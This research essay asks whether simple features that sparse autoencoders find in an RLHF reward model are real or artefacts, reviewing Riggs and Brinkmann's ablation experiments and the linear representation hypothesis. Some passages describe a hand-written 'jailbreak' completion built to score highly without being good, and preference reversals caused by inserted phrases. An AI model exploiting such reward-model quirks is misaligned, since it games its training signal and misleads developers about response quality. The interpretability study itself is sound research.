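# Are the simple features found in reward models real or an artefact of sparse autoencoders?

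## Reward models, sparse autoencoders and the question at issue

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then use its scores instead of human judgements to train a chatbot, because people are too slow to rate every response the chatbot produces in training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot learns to produce responses that score well, so a mistake in the reward model can teach it to respond badly.

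A reward model scores a response without explaining the score. To find explanations, researchers have begun to look inside reward models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal state into parts that a person can label. These parts often look crude. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, found some that lower the score for web addresses and others that raise it for an exchange of thanks. To judge whether the model really scores responses that way, we need to know how it computes the score and what an SAE does to the numbers behind it.

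### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The language model's last component turns an internal vector into about 50,000 numbers, one per possible token. Developers replace that component with one that turns the same vector into a single number, then train the network on comparisons. The reward model therefore starts with everything the language model had encoded, including what it had encoded about language. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes this as a weakness, because the reward model can inherit signals unrelated to quality and amplify them.

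Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one. The standard way to learn from such data is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r may be any number, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

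P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Two pairs show the scale:

- Chosen response 2.0, rejected response 0.5: σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the loss is 0.20.
- Chosen response 0.5, rejected response 2.0: σ(−1.5) = 0.18, so the loss is 1.70.

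Adding 100 to every score does not change how a reward model ranks responses. A score of −7 is therefore not bad in itself, and saying that a feature lowers the score by 1.2 points is informative only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The loss also doesn't depend on whether the network prefers a response for a good reason. If web addresses are more common in rejected responses than in chosen ones, penalising them lowers the average loss. But each pair that this crude rule gets wrong pushes harder on the network's weights than a pair it gets right, because the slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.18 for the correctly ranked pair above and 0.82 for the misranked one. Training therefore pushes the network both towards the rule and towards correcting it. How far the correction goes has to be tested, but it may not go far. Lambert reports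 that developers commonly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting, which leaves few chances to learn from rare exceptions.

### From text to score

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In one of the reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token position separately. Both add their output to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation.

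The score comes from the activation at the last token after the last layer. Call it h. Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales h, the score is

r = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights fixed in training, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". Standard training discards the outputs at every other position, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, so whatever the network has computed about a long response has to reach that one vector to count.

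Because h is the sum of what all the layers added, the score is also a sum, and the contribution of each attention block or MLP is the dot product of its output with w. This makes a reward model easier to analyse than a chatbot, whose output is a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens, so the analyst must choose which tokens to explain. However, only the step from h to the score is linear, and much of the evaluation could happen in the nonlinear operations that produce h.

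### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single coordinate of an activation seldom has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once.

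An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, c and e are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features, and Riggs and Brinkmann learned about 32,000 features per layer for activations of about 4,000 numbers. Training minimises

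‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error pushes the SAE to copy the activation accurately, while the sum of strengths, weighted by λ, pushes it to use few features and to use them weakly. Without that penalty, a large dictionary could copy the activation in endless ways, most of them meaningless to a reader. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes how designs differ in enforcing sparsity. A TopK SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

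Neither term in the SAE's training loss depends on the reward, so training gives no extra weight to reconstructing the parts of an activation that strongly affect the score.

In a made-up four-dimensional example, the activation after the last layer is (3.1, 4.5, 2.8, 0.4), w is (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 2), and the constants are zero. Three features are active.

| Part | Strength | Direction | Part of the activation | Part of the score |
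|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Web address" | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) | −1.00 |
| "Answers the question" | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | +1.00 |
| "Complete sentence" | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | +0.70 |
| Reconstruction error | | | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.4) | +0.65 |
| Total | | | (3.1, 4.5, 2.8, 0.4) | +1.35 |

The reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to reproduce, makes up about half a percent of the activation's squared length but accounts for nearly half of the score. A fourth feature could capture the missing 0.4. It would cut the squared error by 0.16 but raise the penalty by 0.4λ, so if λ is large enough, training will not add the feature. These numbers were chosen to make the point, but reconstruction error in real SAEs is not negligible. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a small language model, and the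 error came to between 1 and 15 percent of the variance.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The procedure assumes that an activation can be written as a weighted sum of directions. Under this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores each concept as a direction in activation space. When several concepts are present, their directions add up, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Elhage and colleagues note that the concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, and that only the step from concepts to activation is linear. For example, a model may need many layers to compute that an answer is sarcastic and still represent the result as one direction.

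Researchers disagree about how much of a model fits the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, so it is little help in predicting whether a new feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim that a feature is linear makes sense only if it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the definition matters. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation, were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 percent accurate at telling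 the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

An SAE returns a list of directions whatever the activations are like, so the list is not evidence that the hypothesis holds. Formal support for the hypothesis is also narrower than its wide use suggests. The theoretical results that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, whereas Riggs and Brinkmann, like most users of SAEs, worked largely on earlier layers.

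### Removing a feature and estimating the effect

At the last layer, we can calculate a feature's contribution to the score directly, as in the table. At earlier layers, we have to measure it by experiment, because later layers transform the contribution before it reaches h. Ablation sets the feature to zero (or to a neutral value such as its average), reruns the rest of the model and records the change in the score. Activation patching is similar, but replaces the value of a feature or component with the value it has on a different input.

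A component's share in the final sum can differ widely from the effect of intervening on it. Nadaf took one pair of responses in each of three categories, on two reward models, and ranked all 64 attention blocks and MLPs by share and by patching effect. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. On one pair, the last MLP had the largest share, 5.60 points, but a patching effect near zero, while the first MLP had an effect of 30.31. With so few pairs, the exact figures are not very reliable. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to parallel paths that make up for a missing late component. This is hard to accept for the last MLP, because there is no later layer to compensate for it.

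Ablation is slow, because every feature needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score with respect to every feature, that is, how fast the score changes for a tiny change in the feature's strength. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the intended change gives the estimated effect:

estimated effect of ablating feature i = (gradient of r with respect to fᵢ) × (0 − fᵢ)

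For the "web address" feature in the table, the gradient is −0.2 and the strength is 5, so the estimated effect of ablation is +1.0, which is exactly right because nothing nonlinear follows. Suppose the same feature sits in an earlier layer, with the same direct effect of −0.2 per unit, and a later layer adds 0.3f − 1.2 whenever that expression is positive, where f is the feature's strength. At f = 5 the gradient is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so the estimate is −0.5, but ablation actually raises the score by 0.7. Averaging the gradient over several points between 5 and 0, a method called integrated gradients, removes most of the error. With four evenly spaced midpoints, the estimate is +0.63.

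It is less clear how often real models behave like this. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for SAE features, except in the earliest layers, where its estimates were too small. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied attention heads and neurons in five families of language models and traced most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the component. Those nonlinearities are also where any correction of a crude rule would have to happen. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that the error can be concentrated, with four components accounting for 80 percent of it in a test on the language model GPT-2. It is sensible to shortlist features with the estimate and confirm them by ablation, as Riggs and Brinkmann did. They used integrated gradients with four steps to pick 300 features out of 32,000, then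 ablated those 300 one at a time.

### The question

Ablation can show that a feature changes the score, but not that the feature's label fairly summarises how the model scores. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Riggs and Brinkmann's post, saying that the features looked very superficial and that penalising web addresses as such seemed a poor thing for a reward model to have learned, since language models have memorised plenty of useful ones. This kind of preference learning may really be that crude. Alternatively, an SAE, which by design can express only simple linear features, may show the rough heuristic and miss more complex computations that compensate for it.

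The two possibilities imply different scores for a response that the heuristic gets wrong, such as a correct answer with a helpful, working link. If the reward model scores by crude rules, that answer's score is too low, and the developer needs better data or a better model. If the SAE has shown only the crude part of a better scoring process, the penalty is active but something else in the network offsets it, and the score is about right. In that case, deleting the "web address" feature would damage a process that worked.

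## The 2024 experiment that found simple features in a reward model

Logan Riggs ran the experiment, using sparse autoencoders that Jannik Brinkmann had trained. Riggs wanted to check whether qualities developers want, such as helpfulness and honesty, raise a reward model's score, and whether unwanted ones, such as flattery, do too. The write-up, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, is an informal forum post, and much of its evidence comes from short prompts Riggs wrote by hand.

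### How the search worked

The experiment used an openly available reward model based on GPT-J, a 2021 language model with 28 layers and, by Riggs's count, 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model's training data came from HH ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic.

Brinkmann trained six Gated SAEs, one each for layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, on about 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. In a standard SAE, the sparsity penalty causes the strength of rightly active features to be underestimated. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE to fix this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A Gated SAE uses one step to determine which features are active and another to estimate their strengths.

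To find the features that affected the reward model's scores, Riggs dropped the longest conversations, scored the rest, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between their two scores. Riggs then used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features and ablated only those, because ablating all 32,000 would have taken about a hundred times as much compute. For each influential feature, Riggs read the examples whose scores ablation had changed most, guessed what activated the feature, and wrote new prompts to test the guess.

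Ablation can show that a feature affects the reward model's score, not just that it correlates with preference. The features Riggs reported did affect the score. *SAFER* (2025), a later study of safety features in a reward model, instead ranks features by how differently they activate on chosen and rejected responses. A feature's activation can differ greatly between the two without the feature affecting the score.

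The choice of pairs is a weaker point of the experiment. The 2,000 pairs are just over 1 percent of HH, and Riggs acknowledges that the search would have missed many features that matter elsewhere in the data. The search may also have favoured crude features, because it left out close pairs, where features that help to tell a good answer from a slightly better one would matter most. Any other method of finding features would have the same bias on these pairs, so the bias is not an artefact of SAEs.

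### Features that lower the score

One feature at layer 12 activated at a strength of about 50 on the word "know" in "I don't know". In one HH pair, the response that people preferred contained this phrase and scored 4.79. When Riggs removed the feature, the score rose to 6.02. The rejected response's score did not change because the feature was not active there. The rise of 1.2 points is similar to the model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses, which Riggs put at 1.0 to 1.4. But this was one of the examples where removing the feature had the largest effect, so its effect is usually smaller.

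In this pair the penalty also fell on the response that people preferred. The same thing happened with a prompt that Riggs wrote to make "I don't know" the intended answer. That answer scored −7.19, lower than "Paris is the capital of France." and lower than a "yo mama" joke.

Repeated text lowered the score too. Riggs found one feature for repetition and then a second, which was active on the punctuation after a repeated passage. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), about nine times the typical size for two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Riggs then averaged over five questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four paraphrases. Ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the control responses. This is among the better-controlled tests in the post because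 it compares exact repeats with both paraphrases and controls.

A group of features responded to web addresses. One was active on the "://" after "https", another on the slash after ".com", and others on other parts of an address. Many of these features had similar directions. When Riggs gave the model responses containing made-up addresses, it scored them lower than an unrelated fact about Paris.

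### Features that raise the score

The reward model scored a response higher when it included a polite exchange, even though the response contained both the thanks and the reply. Riggs took the correct answer "France's capital is Paris." and added "Thank you. No problem!" before or after it. Adding only the thanks raised the score somewhat, and adding the whole exchange raised it a lot. The same held for a second wording of the answer.

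Riggs traced the bonus to four features. One was active on "Thank you!", one on the punctuation after "thank you", and two on parts of "No problem", but only when thanks had come before. Because those two features depended on the earlier thanks, the network must have combined information from several tokens before the layer that the SAE decomposed, so a single direction can represent something more complicated than a word.

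A response could also gain many points by conceding an error with the phrases "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Riggs linked this increase to three features and found the same effect with questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which mammal is the largest and how many planets there are.

Finally, Riggs used the features to write a "jailbreak" completion, a response designed to score well without being good. A chatbot in training might find similar phrases by trial and error. One commenter concluded that RLHF needs to keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour, because one that moves far from it can get high scores that nobody intended.

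These results came from giving the reward model different text and recording its scores, so they would hold even if every SAE in the experiment were faulty. The model did give higher scores to answers with pointless thanks, so that sensitivity is not an artefact of the SAEs. The explanation of how the model produces it does depend on the SAEs, as does the impression that rules of this kind make up most of what the model does.

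That impression comes partly from which features the post displays. Riggs picked features that seemed interesting enough to write prompts for, and mentions only briefly that many others looked like signs of a helpful answer, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar. Several other reward-relevant features were active on film titles and the names of famous people, but Riggs could not write prompts that exploited them. Riggs suspected that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, which would make the original labels wrong.

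Labels can go wrong in this way because they depend on the text that researchers look at. In an earlier project, Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and asked GPT-4 to describe the features. For a model trained with RLHF to write positive film reviews, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned opinions about films, as did 13 of the 50 for the model without that training. It is unlikely that a quarter of the features sampled from a general-purpose model are really about film criticism. The researchers attributed the result to their examples, which were all film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked specific to films. Riggs's "web address" label is based on HH conversations and could be too narrow or too broad for the same reason.

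### What ablation failed to explain

If a group of features were wholly responsible for a penalty, removing them would raise the score to that of a comparable response without the offending text, but Riggs's removals rarely raised it that far.

| Pattern | Effect on the score | Features removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | 1 | Scores rose, but a gap remained; punctuation explained some of it |
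| Repeated text | Lowers it | 2, then several more | Three versions of one response drew level; across more prompts a gap remained |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | 1, then the top 5 | Responses with addresses still scored too low |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | 4 | The bonus disappeared in two variants and shrank in others |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raises it | 3 | The score fell, but some of the bonus remained |

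The errors left after the ablation do not fit the pattern that compensation would produce. Suppose that a fair score for a response with a web address is 0, that the web-address features subtract 3 points, and that some other computation adds 3 points back. The intact model then correctly scores the response at 0. Removing the features should raise the score to +3, which is too high. If the correction itself depends on those features, removing them also removes the correction, and the score stays at about 0. Riggs found instead that the score was too low before the ablation and still too low after it, so whatever remained was also lowering the score.

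This leftover most likely comes from the same heuristic, acting through other web-address features that Riggs did not remove or through other layers. Part of it could also come from the reconstruction error, or from other differences between the responses being compared, as the effect of punctuation shows. If most of it comes from the same heuristic, the SAE made the model's penalty for web addresses look smaller than it was.

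This is evidence against full compensation on these prompts, but it doesn't rule out partial compensation. Suppose the features Riggs removed subtract 3 points, similar features subtract 4, and a correction adds 2. The score is then −5 before ablation and −2 after it. The remaining −2 has the same sign as the heuristic's effect, even though a correction is offsetting part of that effect.

The web-address prompts were also a poor test of whether the reward model corrects its heuristics. Riggs used made-up addresses, which a careful judge would mark down too, though perhaps not below an irrelevant fact. The model would need to correct its heuristic for a real address that helps the user, but the post describes no such prompt. The thanks prompts are a better test. "Thank you. No problem!" does not improve an answer about the capital of France, so a model that corrected its heuristics should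 have cancelled the bonus, but this one did not.

These results all come from artificial text. Riggs's prompts were single-turn and under 100 tokens long, and Riggs warned that the results might not carry over to longer prompts. Ordinary responses may give the model more information to base its score on.

### The poorly reconstructed layer 20

Riggs and Brinkmann had doubts about the later layers, where the SAEs' features were harder to interpret and the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Oddly, the SAE's output at layer 20 pointed in nearly the same direction as the original activation but failed to explain a large share of the variance in activations across inputs.

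An SAE's reconstructions can have a high cosine similarity to the activations and still miss the differences between inputs if all activations have a large part in common. Suppose that half the activations are (100, 3), the other half are (100, −3), and an SAE returns (100, 0) for all of them. The cosine similarity is 0.9996, but the SAE has missed everything that distinguishes one input from another. It is unknown whether this happened at layer 20. If it did, the missing part could include information that the model uses to score.

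Riggs suggested another reason, which is that later layers, especially in a reward model, may not be the sparse sums of directions that SAEs assume. This is the artefact explanation, proposed by the person who ran the experiment, but only as a guess about some layers. It doesn't undermine the finding on "I don't know", which came from layer 12.

The later layers may matter a great deal. For two reward models with 32 layers each, Nadaf multiplied the activation after every layer by the final weights w, as if the network ended there, and recorded where the gap between the better and the worse response first reached half its final size. This happened about nine tenths of the way through one model, on all four kinds of pairs, and between 64 and 78 percent of the way through the other. Layer 20 of GPT-J's 28 is about 71 percent of the way through. If Riggs's reward model resembled the first of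 Nadaf's, most of the gap would have appeared in layers for which Brinkmann trained no SAE.

Nadaf's measure counts only what already lies along w, so it can miss information in a layer that affects the score only after later layers convert it. Ablation avoids this problem because the later layers run again. The list of features also doesn't cover the last eight layers, so a computation there that made the scoring more sensible could affect the results without appearing in the list.

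### The exchange in the comments

One commenter on the post asked whether SAEs had been necessary. Researchers at AI companies already read high-scoring responses, notice that they are longer or contain more thanks, and edit a response to test whether this affects the score. They have found strong spurious preferences this way, including one for long answers.

Riggs replied that features help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens a response to test for a preference for length may also delete the punctuation at the end, and the features would show that second change. Riggs did not expect much from the method, as it stood, for finding unknown flaws across a large dataset. Neither side compared the two approaches on the same reward model. But the challenge also supports the view that the simple rules are real, because a rule that a person can find by reading and editing responses is not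 an artefact of the SAE.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, raised the other challenge, which was whether the SAEs had missed computations that compensate for the crude features. Gwern was thinking of chatbots' habit of rhyming whenever they write poetry, and wondered whether an SAE on ChatGPT's reward model would find a feature as simple as a bonus for rhyming.

Riggs mostly blamed the reward model, which was built on GPT-J, and guessed that it was "just very dumb and learned lots of silly features". Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same problems in a reward model for ChatGPT. But later reward models have also shown crude sensitivities. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed models' preferences by adding a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one.

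Riggs also thought that HH was inconsistent and that the model separated chosen from rejected responses poorly. The average gap in reward between them was 1.04 points over the whole dataset and 1.36 over the roughly 136,000 pairs used in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.36 gives the chosen response an 80 percent chance of being preferred. These averages are rough at best, because together they imply that the model scored the rejected response more than a point higher on average in the remaining 20,000 pairs, which is hard to believe.

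Riggs thought the SAEs had found the relevant features, but conceded to Gwern that they had compressed them inefficiently, splitting what the model treats as one thing into many pieces. Riggs's examples were the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week, and the web-address features, whose directions were more alike than would be expected by chance. A better method would keep such a group together. This is a real fault in the method, but not the one Gwern described. Splitting explains why removing five web-address features was not enough, but it does not suggest that anything in the model was working against the removal.

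The most useful proposal came from nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous commenter, who had searched HH for web addresses and found them more often in rejected responses, but with many exceptions. Those exceptions are where the two explanations come apart. If researchers ran the reward model and the SAE on them, nostalgebraist expected one of four results:

- The model scores the pair wrongly, and with confidence, because it never learned the exceptions.
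- The model scores the pair well enough. The web-address feature is active, but other features outweigh it.
- The model scores the pair well enough, and the web-address feature is weak or inactive. The feature then has conditions that its label leaves out.
- The model scores the pair well enough, but the SAE has not learned the features that would explain why.

The first result would mean that the model is as crude as it looks. The second would mean that the SAE found both the heuristic and the correction, and that the mistake was reporting only the heuristic. The last is closest to Gwern's suspicion, and nostalgebraist thought it conceivable but unlikely.

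Another possibility is that the model scores responses more sensibly when they resemble its training data, and uses crude rules only when the text is strange. Riggs agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the exchange of thanks. As far as Riggs knew, the assistant in HH says "My pleasure" only after the user has said "thank you", and never says both itself. For web addresses, Riggs attributed the result to the weakness of the model and its data, and did not report a test on the exceptions.

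## Where a nonlinear computation could sit, and what would count as compensation

"Linear" could describe how the model computes a feature, how features combine in an activation, or how they affect the score. An SAE puts no limit on how the model computed its features, so it can show the results of a great deal of nonlinear computation, though not all of it. This differs from the assumption behind Gwern's question, that an SAE can express only simple linear features and would miss anything more complex in the reward model.

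### What an SAE assumes to be linear

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text. Whether the text is a question is one example. Under linear representation, the activation is then

activation(text) = z₁(text)·a₁ + z₂(text)·a₂ + …

where each z is a feature and each a is a fixed direction. As Elhage and colleagues noted, only the adding up is linear, so the functions z can be as complicated as the earlier layers are able to compute.

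Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a linear sum of features, from linear accessibility, where a dot product with some fixed vector recovers a feature's value from the activation. An SAE's decoder relies on something close to the first, and its encoder on something close to the second. Linear accessibility is harder to achieve. If k features are active at once, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoding method is allowed, but roughly with k² when decoding must be linear. Adding a constant and an activation function, as an SAE's encoder does, hardly helps. A layer could therefore hold a linear sum of features that an SAE's encoder cannot tell apart. However, the model's own next layer also begins with dot products, so it would have difficulty using those features too.

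"Linear" is also easy to confuse with "one-dimensional". Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a feature's intensity scales its vector. A concept that needs several dimensions can meet both conditions.

### One rule, three ways to store it

Suppose that u is 1 if a response contains a web address and 0 otherwise, that c is 1 if the user asked for an address, and that a reward model's score is

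r = 1 − 2u + 3uc

| Response | Score | Score after ablating u | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Address nobody asked for | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Address the user asked for | 2 | 1 | −1 |

This model scores both kinds of address sensibly. But if 90 percent of the addresses in a dataset were unrequested, ablating u raises the score of responses with addresses by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average. A researcher would probably conclude that the model penalizes addresses. That average depends on the dataset as well as the model. If users asked for a share p of the addresses, the average is 2 − 3p, so the same model would seem to reward addresses when p is above two thirds.

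Reading individual examples may not reveal the mistake. Riggs read the examples whose scores changed most after ablation. In this case, those would all be addresses nobody asked for. Plotting the change for every example would work better because it would show one cluster at +2 and another at −1.

Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on the hand-written prompts, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the score of every response on which it was active. If the model had followed a rule like the one above, removing the feature should have lowered the score of "I don't know" where that was the intended answer. This result counts against such a rule for "I don't know", although the test was small and the expected change in sign depends on where the model computes the product uc.

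Suppose that a layer before the SAE's has already computed it. A single MLP neuron can do this, since ReLU(u + c − 1) is 1 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives a similar example, in which an MLP detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together and adds a direction for playing basketball. If the reward model writes the neuron's output to a direction of its own, v, the rule becomes

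r = 1 − 2u + 3v

The score is now linear in the features, and an SAE can find both. Ablating u raises the score by 2 whether or not the user asked for the address, so the score for a requested address rises from 2 to 4. Ablating v instead lowers that score from 2 to −1.

The model could also have one feature, s, for addresses nobody asked for, and keep v for requested ones, with no feature for addresses in general:

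r = 1 − 2s + v

The scores are again the same, but this time there is no crude rule to correct. A researcher could easily label s "web address" because nine in ten addresses activate it, and only the label would be wrong.

Storing combinations like v does not require many neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a layer that detects every pair among m yes-or-no features. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. The paper's design needs about m^(2/3), or 100 before constants and logarithmic factors. Each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are active, and averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair gives an estimate of whether both features in that pair are active. This works only if few features are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes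 a toy circuit for the same task. Its weights take only two values, and it stores the answers with some noise for a further linear layer to read. These results make it plausible that a reward model has directions for combinations such as "address and asked for", but neither paper includes a search for one in a reward model.

### Four places for a correction

Nonlinear computation before the SAE's layer does not interfere with an SAE, because the SAE receives the result. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that depends on this. They trained an SAE on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 language model, discarded the later layers, and made the score a weighted sum of the SAE's feature strengths at the last token. They then trained the layers they had kept and the weights in the sum on human preferences, while keeping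 the SAE's encoder fixed.

The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. GPT-4.1 was well ahead on factuality, at 82.9 against 68.5, but the overall results show that adding up SAE features need not produce crude scores. Because nothing nonlinear came after the SAE, training could push any correction the model needed into the first half of the network. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint and can make the correction later.

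A user's request comes before the response, so a model can use it when processing an address in the response. A feature on the address cannot reflect an explanation that follows, because that explanation can affect only later tokens.

The nonlinearity could be in how the layer represents a concept. A model may store a concept along a curve, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) discusses. A linear output can then peak at a middle value of the concept, whereas with a single straight direction it could only rise or fall steadily as the concept gets stronger. Suppose a layer stores response length as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with θ running from 0° for a very short response to 180° for a very long one. With output weights (0, 1), the score is sin θ, which is highest for medium length. An SAE would have to cover this half-circle with several straight directions,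 and someone who examined only the direction for long responses would not see that the score rises with length before it falls.

An activation can also contain a part that appears only when two features occur together. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to the decoder and finds, for example, that "coffee" and "star" together represent Starbucks. An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each such pair, so it will miss the combination if its dictionary has no room for that feature.

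Gwern's worry is most serious when the nonlinear computation sits in later layers. If the SAE's layer holds u and c separately and a later MLP combines them, the SAE can list both features correctly without showing that one changes the effect of the other. Ablation measures the right change for each response, but researchers lose this interaction when they average and rank the changes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain an address, and 10 of those addresses were requested. Ablating u changes the scores by a total of 90 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 190 points, ignoring signs. Ablating c changes them by 10 × 3 = 30, because the request matters only when there is an address. A search like Riggs's, which keeps only the most influential features, could keep u and drop c, even if the SAE had learned both perfectly.

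The closer the SAE is to the output, the less room there is for features to interact. Immediately before the output there is almost none. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write out the score at that point. If h is the final activation, w the output weights, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, then

r = (w·d₁)f₁ + (w·d₂)f₂ + … + constant + w·(reconstruction error)

Each w·dᵢ is the same for every response, so removing two features changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. This is slightly inexact if the model normalises h before the output. If a feature is perpendicular to the rest of h and makes up 1 percent of h's squared length, removing it increases the other contributions by about 0.5 percent. If it makes up half the squared length, they increase by 41 percent.

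Finding that features add up at the last layer is therefore not evidence that a reward model is crude. Any model with a linear output would give almost the same result, however sophisticated its earlier evaluation. Researchers who want to test for interactions have to look in earlier layers.

Interactions in earlier layers are not always corrections, and their size alone does not show what they do. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested 20 pairs of related SAE features in a model of gene activity in cells. In every pair, removing both features had less effect than the sum of removing each alone, and the pattern was stronger for groups of three. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3uc can produce the same pattern without any. For a requested address, removing u changes the score by −1, removing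 c changes it by −3, and removing both changes it by −1 rather than −4. Telling a correction from duplicated features requires checking whether each removal raises or lowers the score on particular responses.

If the SAE never learned the direction v, the correction is in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce. This could easily happen with memorised web addresses, because a feature for any one address would be very rare. Olah describes a similar gap in an SAE with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the language model, Claude, had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times more features to find. Riggs's SAEs were far smaller, so they would almost certainly miss features for individual addresses. They would be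 more likely to find a single direction for "this address is real", if the model has one.

Beigi and colleagues try to keep such information by adding a term to the SAE's training loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. The second term penalises errors that change the score, even if they are a tiny part of the activation. This term is easy to write at the last layer, where w is known. At an earlier layer, the errors that affect the score can differ between responses because later operations are nonlinear.

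### Why some linear features do not show that all are linear

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) argues that only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, has good support. Smith considers it much more speculative that all or the vast majority of features are directions, which is the strong version. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, also warns against finding examples that fit a theory and then assuming they are typical.

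SAE researchers often also assume that a person can understand each direction on its own. Smith calls the combination of this assumption and the strong version the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. To conclude from a list of crude features that the reward model is crude, one has to assume something like this hypothesis and also that the list is nearly complete.

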